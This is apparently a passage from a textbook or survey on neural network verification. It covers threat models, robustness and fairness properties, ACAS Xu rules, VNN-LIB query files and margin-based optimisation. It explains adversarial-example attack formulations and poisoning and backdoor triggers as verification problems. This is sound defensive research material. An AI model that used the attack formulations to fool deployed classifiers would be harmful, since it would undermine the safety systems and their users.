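A white-box attack may succeed where a black-box attack finds nothing, because the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can and more. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results, reasoning that if a network appears more robust against the white-box attacker, the evaluation is probably incomplete.

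A counterexample shows that the property is false, but the danger from an attacker with limited access may still be small. The verifier normally has white-box access to the network, so it may find a bad input that an outsider with only a hundred queries would almost certainly miss.

Knowing what has been proved can also help an attacker get around the proof. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that attackers who know the published robustness radius can skip searching inside it and go straight to larger changes, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The proof remains valid inside the radius, but a system's owner usually cares about attacks outside it too.

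### Assumption or property

So far, E has included the perturbation set. Dreossi and colleagues themselves divide the problem differently in their 2019 formalization. They put all three constraints of Definition 1, including the distance limit, into the specification, so E contains only the attacker's access to the network. In solver terminology, the input set is a precondition and the requirement on the output is a postcondition.

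The choice makes no logical difference. With the set in E, the claim is:

for every x* in P(x), f(x*) = f(x)

With the set in φ, the environment may supply any input, and the claim is:

for every x*, if x* is in P(x), then f(x*) = f(x)

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both claims therefore fail in exactly the same case, when some x* satisfies

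x* ∈ P(x) and f(x*) ≠ f(x)

A solver receives this query together with formulas for the network. In the two-class example with the square as P(x), B wins at the point (2, 0), but this refutes neither claim. The environment never supplies that point under the first claim, and the "if" part of the second claim is false there.

Whether the limit on the attacker is in E or φ affects how people read a result. Suppose a sticker changes forty pixels drastically and a car misses a stop sign. If the limit was in E, an assumption behind the proof was false, and the engineers know they need a better model of the attacker. If it was in φ, the network met its specification, and it is less obvious that anything needs fixing. Keeping the limit in E therefore seems preferable, because somebody then has to justify it, for instance by citing a sensor's rated error.

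Checking the assumption during use is difficult because the system receives x* but not x. A partial solution is to run the verifier on the input that arrives. Suppose it proves that the label is constant within distance ε of x*. If the attacker moved x by at most ε, then x is also within ε of x*, so f(x) = f(x*) and the network gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. Cullen and colleagues object that this shows neither whether an attack took place nor whether the label is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label would always pass the check. They are right, and the check still depends on the assumption that the attacker stayed within ε.

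### When the set does not match the threat

A camera on a moving robot surely shakes by more than MetaRoom's example distance of 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre. MetaRoom's tasks are useful for comparing verifiers, but a proof at that radius would not reassure the robot's owner. Competition designers often choose tasks for their difficulty. For the vision-transformer benchmark, they discarded images for which an attack succeeded or a basic method found a proof, and for the power-grid benchmark, they adjusted the perturbation according to whether a simple attack could find a violation.

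A set can also be so large that the correct label changes within it. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. The sets around a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck would both contain this grey image. A network that labels both pictures correctly can't be robust around both, because it would have to give the grey image two labels. Avoiding this conflict requires pictures with different true labels to be more than 2ε apart. Mangal and colleagues assume a distance of at least 2ε, which still allows a conflict at exactly 2ε, where the midpoint belongs to both balls.

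The most serious criticism is that norm balls leave out what attackers really do. Consider a 28-by-28 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, the largest change possible in any norm, yet a person would barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues also argue that attackers seldom need to be subtle. They classify attackers by what really limits them:

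| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can detect the change | They found no convincing case |
| The content must survive | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to evade detection |
| The input must look innocent | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| The input must do its job | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

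They point out that knocking over the stop sign takes no expertise and always works. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the norm-ball problem a "toy game". It considers the problem valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but says it does not model real-world security.

Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in a small norm ball is a minimal requirement. An attacker who can repaint a sign can also change it slightly, so a network that fails under slight changes is also unsafe against this stronger attacker. They also argue that nobody can write down "means the same to a person" as a formal condition. Training a second network to judge similarity would not solve this, because the attacker could fool both networks at once. Norm balls are at least unambiguous, and they reappear in the sets for rotation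 and fog as limits on the settings z.

These replies justify the research better than they justify relying on its proofs for security. A counterexample in a small ball is a problem under almost any threat model, but a proof for the ball is reassuring only if the attacker is confined to it. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that norm robustness can carry over to other kinds of change, but it hardly did in the colour-shift experiment. The proofs are most convincing where the limit on the input change has a physical source. If a temperature sensor is accurate to within half a degree, a box extending half a degree either side of the reading describes the possible errors directly.

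### Attackers who change the network

All of these sets assume that the network is fixed before the attacker acts. Someone who can alter its stored weights breaks this assumption. In the two-class network, lowering A's bias from 2.5 to 1.5 makes B win at (1, 0), where B scores 2. The claim to prove then needs a second "for every", with w as the stored weights and W(w) as the altered versions the attacker can produce:

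for every w* in W(w) and every x* in P(x), the network with weights w* gives x* the correct label

Most verifiers expect a file with fixed weights, although NNV, one of the tools at VNN-COMP, can also handle some weight changes.

Attackers who tamper with training data act even earlier. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia describe this as a game in which the attacker adds a limited number of examples to the developer's training set, and the developer trains on the combined set. A guarantee has to hold for every network that could result, so S now includes the training procedure. The property also has to refer to the correct label. If it required only that the label stay constant around x, a network that the attacker had taught to mislabel x and the inputs around it would satisfy the property.

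A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The order of the quantifiers also changes. A perfect trigger is a single pattern t such that, for every input x, adding t to x produces the attacker's label, whereas an adversarial example needs to work on only one input. To rule out a perfect trigger, a verifier must show that every allowed pattern fails on at least one input. Proving local robustness at many separate inputs would be enough only if their perturbation sets included the trigger, and a small L∞ ball around an image does not include a bright patch in its corner.

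## Writing the correctness property

With the network fixed and the attacker's inputs collected in P(x), someone still has to write the correctness property φ as a formula. A small mistake in the formula can change what a proof means.

### Robustness in symbols

Suppose a network computes scores y₁, …, yₙ for n classes, and c is the correct class of the original input x. Untargeted robustness excludes every wrong label:

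for every x* in P(x) and every class j other than c, y_c > y_j at x*

This is the same as a positive margin on the whole of P(x). Targeted robustness excludes only one wrong label, t:

for every x* in P(x), some other class scores higher than t at x*

Targeted robustness is weaker than untargeted robustness but sometimes sufficient. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is more dangerous than mistaking it for a give-way sign, so an engineer with little computing time might rule out "speed limit" first. With ten classes, untargeted robustness is equivalent to nine targeted properties taken together.

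Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness by scores instead of labels. If x* is within ε of x, each score may change by at most δ. The two definitions can disagree. The stop sign scores 4.1 for the correct label and 3.8 for "speed limit". If δ is 0.1, the margin stays at 0.1 or more and the label is safe. If δ is 0.2, the scores could become 3.9 and 4.0, so the label could change even though the property holds. A change that raises the correct score from 4.1 to 9 violates the property, although it makes the label safer.

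### Collision-avoidance rules

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the oldest benchmark in the field. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to it, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (y₁), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers select the highest.

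According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the original properties came from the engineers who designed the software. There are now ten. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In the list that Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, give, this becomes

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
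then y₁ > min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. "Directly ahead" has become "within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead", and "moving towards" has become "within 2.4 degrees of head-on". An intruder 1,400 feet away falls outside the rule, however dangerous it is.

Property 2 covers an intruder that is distant and much slower:

if ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60,
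then y₁ ≤ max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

The rule requires only that the network not rank "clear of conflict" last. It doesn't require the network to rank it first, even though the intruder is more than ten miles away. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues show a network that still ranks it last in part of this region.

A property also needs a list of the networks it applies to. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues list 36 networks for property 2 and 42 for property 3. VNN-COMP checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 tasks. A violation found in VNN-COMP may therefore involve a network that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues do not list for that property.

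### Ranges, monotonicity, fairness and equivalence

The simplest properties require that L ≤ f(x) ≤ U for every input x in a given set. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft parts, contributed a benchmark of this kind to VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Its networks predict a component's remaining useful life from sensor readings, and some of its properties require the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges.

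Monotonicity concerns the direction in which an output moves. In the two-class network from earlier, raising x₁ while x₂ stays the same never lowers B's score, because x₁ enters both ReLUs with a plus sign. For an output f and an input i, the general property is

for all x and x′ with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs equal, f(x′) ≥ f(x)

NN4Sys has properties like this for networks that estimate how many database records match a query.

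The words "all other inputs equal" are easy to forget. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a formula for monotonicity that lets the other inputs vary freely. The formula requires that the output not increase, but the problem is the same. In the two-class network, going from (1, 2) to (1, 0) leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers B's score from 3 to 2, which would count as a violation. Taken literally, the formula holds only if the output depends on no input except i. Two input vectors with the same value of i satisfy its condition in either order, so neither output can be larger than the other. A verifier would correctly report a violation for almost any useful network, and the developer might then try to repair a network that has nothing wrong with it.

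Individual fairness requires that sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, make no difference to a decision:

for all x and x′ that agree on every non-sensitive feature, f(x) = f(x′)

Boetius and Leue themselves call a criterion of this kind overly simplistic, because developers can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive features from the network. A lender's network that never receives an applicant's ethnicity passes automatically, even if it relies on the applicant's postcode, which provides much the same information.

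Equivalence compares two networks on a set R of inputs:

for every x in R, f₁(x) = f₂(x)

Bollig points out that if f₂ is much smaller than f₁, a proof of equivalence lets an engineer replace the large network with the small one, at least for inputs in R. Looser versions of equivalence require only that the scores differ by at most ε, or that the top few classes agree.

For networks with a single numerical output, *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) obtains several of these properties from one template. Under this template, if x′ − x″ lies within certain limits, then f(x′) − f(x″) must also lie within certain limits.

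| Property | Limits on the inputs | Limits on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Every feature differs by at most δ | Differ by at most ε |
| Individual fairness | Protected features differ freely, the rest are equal | Differ by at most ε |
| Monotonicity | x′ is no larger than x″ in the chosen features, the rest are equal | f(x′) is no larger than f(x″) |

### Local and global properties

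A local property concerns inputs near one known data point, while a global property concerns the whole input space. Local robustness can be checked one run at a time, because the label of x is already known and the verifier only has to compare f(x*) with it. Global robustness has no fixed x, so it has to compare two runs:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x′)

Properties that relate several runs of the same system are called hyperproperties. Global robustness is one, because a counterexample to it is a pair of inputs, neither of which need be wrong by itself. An ordinary verifier can check such a property through self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats the pair (x, x′) as a single, longer input.

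The formula above is false for nearly every useful classifier. In the two-class network, A always scores 2.5, while B scores 2.4 at (1.2, 0) and 2.6 at (1.3, 0), so these two inputs have different labels although they are only 0.1 apart. A smaller ε doesn't help, because there are closer pairs on either side of (1.25, 0), where the scores are equal. The same happens at every decision boundary. If the inputs can vary continuously, steps of at most ε connect any two of them. Under the property, the label can't change at any step, so only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy it.

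Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, repair the definition by exempting inputs about which the network is unsure. They use softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(y)ᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₙ))

The largest of these numbers is the confidence. The repaired property, with a threshold κ, is

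for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, f(x) = f(x′)

At both (1.2, 0) and (1.3, 0) the confidence is about 0.525. With κ = 0.6, this pair is no longer a counterexample.

Athavale and colleagues tested the property on networks of up to 50 neurons. For a network that rates people as good or bad credit risks, they found counterexamples below κ = 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. They tested fairness in the same way. A network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, treated two people of different ethnicity differently even at κ = 0.99. They could prove it fair only at 0.999, so the guarantee doesn't cover a defendant whom the network classifies with 95% confidence.

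Low thresholds also need care. A network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 was globally robust for confidence thresholds above 0.5. With two classes, the confidence is always at least 0.5, so a threshold just above that exempts hardly any inputs. A network can then pass only if its label rarely changes between close inputs, perhaps because it gives almost everyone the same label, or because its inputs are categories and no two categories count as close.

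A more basic weakness is that confidence depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply every score in the two-class network by ten, the labels stay the same, but the confidence at (1.2, 0) rises from 0.525 to 0.731, so the pair is again a counterexample at κ = 0.6. If we instead divide every score by a large enough number, the network is never confident on a given bounded set of inputs, and the property holds trivially there. A proof is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the network's confidence exceeds κ on real data.

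Boetius and Leue describe two other repairs from earlier work. One limits how much the scores may change between close inputs and ignores the labels, so close inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can still satisfy it. The other gives the network an extra output, ⊥, for "not robust here", and requires two close inputs to share a label unless at least one of them receives ⊥. A network that always outputs ⊥ would satisfy this property, so here too one has to check how often the exemption applies.

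### Solvers receive the negation

Because a solver searches for a counterexample, the file it receives describes a violation, which is the negation of φ. For the two-class network, the query describes a point of the square where B scores at least as much as A. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line with the version number, it looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

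(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

VNN-LIB indices start at zero, so X[0] is x₁, X[1] is x₂, Y[0] is A's score and Y[1] is B's. The operator comes before the two values it compares. The weights are in a separate ONNX file. The type `real` lets the solver ignore the rounding that happens when a computer runs the network.

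If the solver returns "sat" (satisfiable), some X meets all five conditions at once, so φ is false. The solver also returns this X as a counterexample. If it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), no such X exists, and φ is proved.

The language has no "for every", so the person writing the query has to negate the property by hand, and this can go wrong in several ways. For example, if they forget the negation and write `(> Y[0] Y[1])` in the last line, the solver returns sat with a point such as (0, 0), where the network behaves correctly.

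Confusing "and" with "or" is more dangerous. With a third class, C, the network fails if B or C reaches A's score, so the last line should be

```
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

Two separate assert lines would describe a point where B and C both reach A's score. If only B ever reaches it, the solver returns unsat and the false property appears proved. Separate lines are correct for property 3 of ACAS Xu, however, because the violation is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which means y₁ must be at most each of y₂, y₃, y₄ and y₅.

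Contradictory input bounds, such as X[0] ≥ 1 and X[0] ≤ −1, make the query unsat for every network. A verifier's soundness does not protect against any of these mistakes, because its answer to the query as written is correct.

### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so developers wrote a separate parser for each tool, and the tools accepted slightly different files. By convention, names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. A query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. It could not specify whether the solver should calculate with real numbers or with the rounded numbers that computers use. The standard also did not define what a query meant mathematically, so nobody could prove that a solver handled queries correctly.

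Designers of other query languages have an easier task. SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers, puts the whole problem into one file. A VNN-LIB query depends on a file in the loosely defined ONNX format, which also keeps changing. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, deal with this by means of a "network theory". This is a list of everything that a model format has to supply before a query about its models can have a meaning:

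- the types of number it allows, and what each type contains
- what counts as a model, and how to refer to the output of any step inside it
- the mathematical function that a model computes
- how comparison and arithmetic work on its numbers

They defined the grammar, typing rules and meaning of queries in terms of this list, and checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. When a new version of ONNX appears, somebody has to write a new network theory, but VNN-LIB can stay the same.

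This makes the meaning of a query precise only if someone also defines the meaning of the model. Roy and colleagues note that ONNX still lacks such a definition, and that the working group on a stricter version has not announced a release date.

The typing rules catch some errors before the solver starts. For example, a query can't compare a whole number with a rounded decimal, or use an index outside the declared shape.

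Version 2.0 can also express hyperproperties directly. The following query describes a violation of monotonicity in the two-class network, in which x₁ stays the same or rises, x₂ is unchanged and B's score falls:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))

(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
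(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
(assert (< V[1] Y[1]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` declares that g is the same model file as f, which lets a solver reuse results about one copy for the other. The correct answer is unsat. Without the line that keeps x₂ equal, the answer would be sat, with a pair such as (1, 2) and (1, 0). A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining.

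Users still have to negate the property by hand. They also have to bound each input number separately, so a robustness query for a small image can run to a couple of thousand lines. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which users can write "for every perturbation" directly and leave the translation to software.

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version. Four of the six in the extended track came only in 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks and one on pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. The tools could read most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't support. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers hope to use only 2.0 next year.

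### When nobody can write the property down

For most neural network tasks, such as recognising dogs, none of these formulas expresses correctness, so a verifier can only prove a substitute property like robustness.

A proof that a network is robust, individually fair or monotone may be of little use by itself. A network that gives every input the same answer has all three properties and even satisfies the naive form of global robustness, so proving all of them would not distinguish it from a good network. Ruling it out requires labelled data, which a person or some other process has to supply.

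Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but that for most tasks nobody has defined that set mathematically. Specifications usually cover a small region around each known data point instead, which leaves out most new photographs.

Bollig proposes verifying the desirable properties that people can write down, and ACAS Xu is a good example. Hardly anyone would dispute that "clear of conflict" is wrong when an aircraft is approaching head-on, even though the system's rules don't define the best advice for every encounter.

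Such rules can leave most of the network's behaviour open, however. Property 7 spans every angle, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, but it applies to only one network and requires only that the network never advise a strong turn. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that volume. Volume is a crude measure of importance, since this region contains some of the most dangerous encounters, but a network could obey property 3 and still give terrible advice almost everywhere else.

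A specification can also compare the network with a trusted reference. This works well for a learned index, because the database contains the true position of every record and the specification can require the prediction to be within a fixed distance of it. The power-grid benchmark is similar, since engineers know the equations that a good prediction has to satisfy. In both cases people can define the right answer without the network, and they use the network because it is fast.

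For an image classifier, the only available reference is usually another trained network. A network proved equivalent to the reference shares its mistakes, so if the reference labels a photo of a wolf as a dog, the new network does too. Such a proof is useful to someone compressing a network they are already satisfied with, but it does not show that the original network is correct.

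## Turning the question into an optimisation problem

A property such as φ is either true or false, which gives a search little guidance. If a program alters a stop sign and the classifier still labels it correctly, the result doesn't show how close the alteration came to changing the label. Seshia and colleagues point out that goals in formal methods are yes-or-no conditions, while goals in machine learning are functions to minimise. They suggest giving logical formulas numerical values as one way to reconcile the two. A classifier's margin is already such a value.

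### The smallest margin

Write m(x*) for the margin at an input x*. Robustness requires a positive margin at every x* in P(x), so only the worst input matters:

φ holds exactly when the minimum of m(x*) over all x* in P(x) is greater than 0

If the smallest margin is positive, so are all the others. If it is zero or negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. (A smallest margin exists as long as the margin varies continuously and the set is bounded and includes its edges.)

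The two-class network is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most r. Expanding the two ReLUs shows that B's score is the largest of these four sums:

0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁

Neither coordinate exceeds r in size, so none of the sums exceeds 2r, and 2x₁ equals 2r whenever x₁ = r. The smallest margin is therefore

2.5 − 2r

For the original square, with r = 1, this is 0.5. The network reaches this value at every point of the square where x₁ = 1. At (1, 0.3), for example, the ReLUs output 1.3 and 0.7. So A wins on the whole square, and φ is true.

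There were four sums because each of the two ReLUs can be on or off. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Without ReLUs the problem would be easy. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) recall that if the difference between a linear classifier's two scores is w·x + b, changing x by a vector of L2 length ε can lower it by at most ε times the L2 length of w. They show that finding the exact optimum for general networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Some verifiers therefore compute only bounds on the minimum, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

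### Minimum for "and", maximum for "or"

Most specifications contain several inequalities. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities on the outputs to a single number. The same approach extends to "if … then" and "for every":

| Formula | Number that must be positive |
|---|---|
| F₁ > 0 and F₂ > 0 | min(F₁, F₂) |
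| F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0 | max(F₁, F₂) |
| if F₁ ≤ 0, then F₂ > 0 | max(F₁, F₂) |
| for every x* in P(x), F(x*) > 0 | the minimum of F over P(x) |

A similar translation exists in Gödel logic, a logic with degrees of truth. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) discusses this logic as a way to state properties of networks.

Untargeted robustness is an "and" condition because the correct class must score higher than every other class, so the margin is the minimum of the score differences. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is an "or" condition because at least one other score must be lower than y₁, the score for "clear of conflict", so the margin is the maximum of y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₃, y₁ − y₄ and y₁ − y₅. Since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, an engineer can append the whole formula to the network as extra layers. The merged network has one output, and verifying any property means checking whether that output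 is positive on the whole input set. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give this as the form of problem that α,β-CROWN solves in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

A verifier can prove the parts of an "and" one at a time, but this doesn't work for an "or". For example, if F₁ = x and F₂ = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 2, each falls to −1 somewhere, yet the larger of the two is never below 0.5. α,β-CROWN therefore keeps the alternatives together and splits the input set into pieces, where one positive alternative per piece is enough. In this example, F₂ is positive for x up to 0.5, and F₁ is positive from there on.

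Only the sign of the final number has a fixed meaning. Suppose someone moves the limit on the attacker from E into φ, so that the two-class property becomes "if no coordinate changes by more than 1, then A wins". By the "if … then" rule, the number to minimise over the whole plane is

max(largest coordinate change − 1, 2.5 − B)

Its minimum is 1/6, at x₁ = 7/6, whereas the smallest margin on the square was 0.5. Both are positive, so the verdict is the same, but 1/6 is hard to interpret because it mixes distances and scores.

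Properties that hold with no margin also need care. The Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| from the one-dimensional controller falls by |x|/2 at each step. This fall is zero at the target, x = 0, so its minimum is zero and a verifier can't prove that V always decreases. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, one millionth in their example code, but the proof then no longer excludes a tiny increase in V.

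### Minimising the change or maximising the damage

Definition 1 has two adjustable numbers, the distance limit α and the required damage β. In Definition 2, Dreossi and colleagues turn it into an optimisation problem by letting one of them vary. The task is to find an x* that meets the three constraints and does one of the following:

- minimises the perturbation α, for a fixed β
- maximises the damage β, for a fixed α

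Strictly speaking, α and β are parameters that don't depend on x*, but the definition makes sense if α stands for the distance from x to x* and β for the damage that x* causes.

In the two-class network, let the damage be B's score minus A's, so that a tie is zero damage. The greatest damage within radius r is 2r − 2.5, the negative of the smallest margin. At r = 1 it is −0.5, so the attack fails. The smallest perturbation that produces a tie has size r = 1.25, where 2r − 2.5 = 0. One such tie occurs at the point (1.25, 0).

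The same link holds for any network. Let M(r) be the smallest margin within radius r. A larger ball contains the smaller ones, so M(r) never rises as r grows, and the smallest perturbation that causes a failure is the first r at which M(r) is zero or less. Finding the greatest damage at every radius therefore also gives the smallest perturbation. Conversely, finding the smallest perturbation for every level of damage gives the greatest damage at each radius. In the example, damage β requires a perturbation of r = 1.25 + β/2, and solving for β gives 2r − 2.5. The argument requires sets that grow with a radius, so it does not apply to the boxes around reworded chatbot questions, which have no radius to vary.

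In practice a yes-or-no verifier is enough, because a binary search can find the radius. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this with Reluplex, an early sound and complete verifier. For the two-class network, the search would run as follows:

1. Start with the range 0 to 2, since (2, 0) is a known counterexample.
2. Test radius 1. The verifier proves robustness, so the answer lies between 1 and 2.
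3. Test radius 1.5. The verifier returns a counterexample, so the answer lies between 1 and 1.5.
4. Keep halving the range. After 11 tests it is narrower than 0.001.

The two versions of Definition 2 lead to two ways of measuring a network's robustness, by the average distance to the nearest adversarial example or by the accuracy against the worst attack within a fixed radius. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes both. The distance has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying every score in the two-class network by ten raises the smallest margin at radius 1 from 0.5 to 5, but the nearest tie is still 1.25 away.

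### Two attacks in this form

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimised the perturbation. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, their problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1

The condition on the label is awkward to handle, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

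where the loss is low when the network strongly prefers l. They then searched for a value of c at which the result actually had label l. The paper specifies the smallest such c, but a higher c makes perturbations more expensive, so the largest c that still works gives the smallest perturbation and is presumably what they meant. With a convex loss, one whose graph curves only upwards, the method would be exact. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so the method may return an adversarial image that is farther from x than necessary.

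Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, maximised the damage. Their formula is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the list of weights, y is the correct label, S is the set of allowed changes, and L is the loss. The minimisation over θ is training. For a network with fixed weights, only the inner maximum remains, which Mądry and colleagues describe as the problem of attacking that network.

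A common choice for L is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the softmax value of the correct class. With two classes, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss rises whenever the margin falls, so maximising the loss and minimising the margin give the same input. In the two-class network at radius 1, the greatest loss is 0.474, which is below the loss of 0.693 (ln 2) when the two classes tie.

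With three or more classes, the two problems can have different answers. Suppose P(x) contains one input with softmax values 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another with 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, where the correct class is listed first. The losses are 0.92 and 0.80, so maximising the loss would select the first input, which the network labels correctly, over the second, which it labels wrongly. A greatest loss below ln 2 proves robustness, because the correct class then has more than half of the total probability everywhere in P(x), but a greatest loss above ln 2 is inconclusive. A verifier should therefore work with the margin.

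### Where the 2019 formalisation is loose

Dreossi and colleagues express this attack in terms of Definition 1 by writing the target behaviour constraint as

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ β

The maximum runs over every allowed change, so the constraint does not depend on the particular x* that the attacker has to find. In the two-class network with radius 1.5, the greatest damage is 0.5. The constraint is therefore satisfied with β = 0, and even the original input (0, 0) would count as adversarial, although class A's score is 2.5 higher than the other class's there. The summary table in the same paper gives the correct constraint, L(θ, x*, y) ≥ β, which evaluates L only at x*.

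Their treatment of verification has a similar problem. As mentioned earlier, they write the property itself where the violation belongs:

for every x*, f(x*) = f(x)

The slot is meant for a condition on one input, but the "for every" covers all inputs, because the distance limit is in a separate constraint. Under a literal reading, a network that gives every input the same label would count as failing, and the two-class network could never fail, because it labels some inputs A and others B.

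The target behaviour for an untargeted attack is f(x*) ≠ f(x), a condition on one input. Verification means proving that Definition 1 has no solution. Under Definition 2, it means proving that the smallest harmful perturbation is larger than the permitted α, or equivalently that the greatest damage within α is less than β. The summary table again has a suitable form, in which the output at x* lies outside the permitted set.

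Meng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by putting the distance limit and the equal outputs into a single "if … then" statement about one perturbed input.

### Closing in from both sides

Let m_min be the smallest margin over P(x). Running the network on any input in P(x) gives a margin that is at least m_min, so every attack, successful or not, supplies an upper bound. A relaxation replaces the values that the network can really take with a larger, simpler set. A minimum over a larger set can only be lower or equal, so every relaxation supplies a lower bound:

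bound from a relaxation ≤ m_min ≤ margin found by an attack

A verifier rarely needs m_min itself, only its sign. There are three possible outcomes:

| Lower bound | Lowest margin found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Property proved |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Counterexample found |
| Zero or negative | Positive | Undecided |

A positive lower bound together with a counterexample is impossible, so a program that reports both contains an error.

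In the two-class network, evaluating the margin at (0.5, 0.5) gives an upper bound of 1.5 on m_min, and evaluating it at (1, 0) lowers the bound to 0.5. For a crude lower bound, each ReLU receives at most 2 on the square, so B scores at most 4 and the margin is at least −1.5. So m_min lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the property is undecided. No attack can lower the upper bound further, because 0.5 is the true minimum, so deciding the property requires a better lower bound.

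α,β-CROWN works from both sides in order of cost, according to Li and colleagues. It first runs an attack, then computes a quick lower bound, and splits the input set only if neither settles the matter. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the same stopping rule for such splitting: stop when the lower bound rises above zero or an input with a negative output turns up.

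The smallest harmful perturbation can also be bounded from both sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound on its size, and a proof that no harmful perturbation exists within some radius gives a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues measured how tight the attack's bound is on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Of 90 searches for the true minimum under the L∞ norm, 38 finished. In these, a strong attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, and the proved minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result, so an attack's distance can considerably overstate a network's robustness.

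### Lower bounds from multipliers

Lagrangian duality, a standard technique in optimisation, provides lower bounds by replacing equations with penalties. Write z₁ and z₂ for the inputs to the two ReLUs. The problem at radius 1 is then

minimise 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

subject to z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

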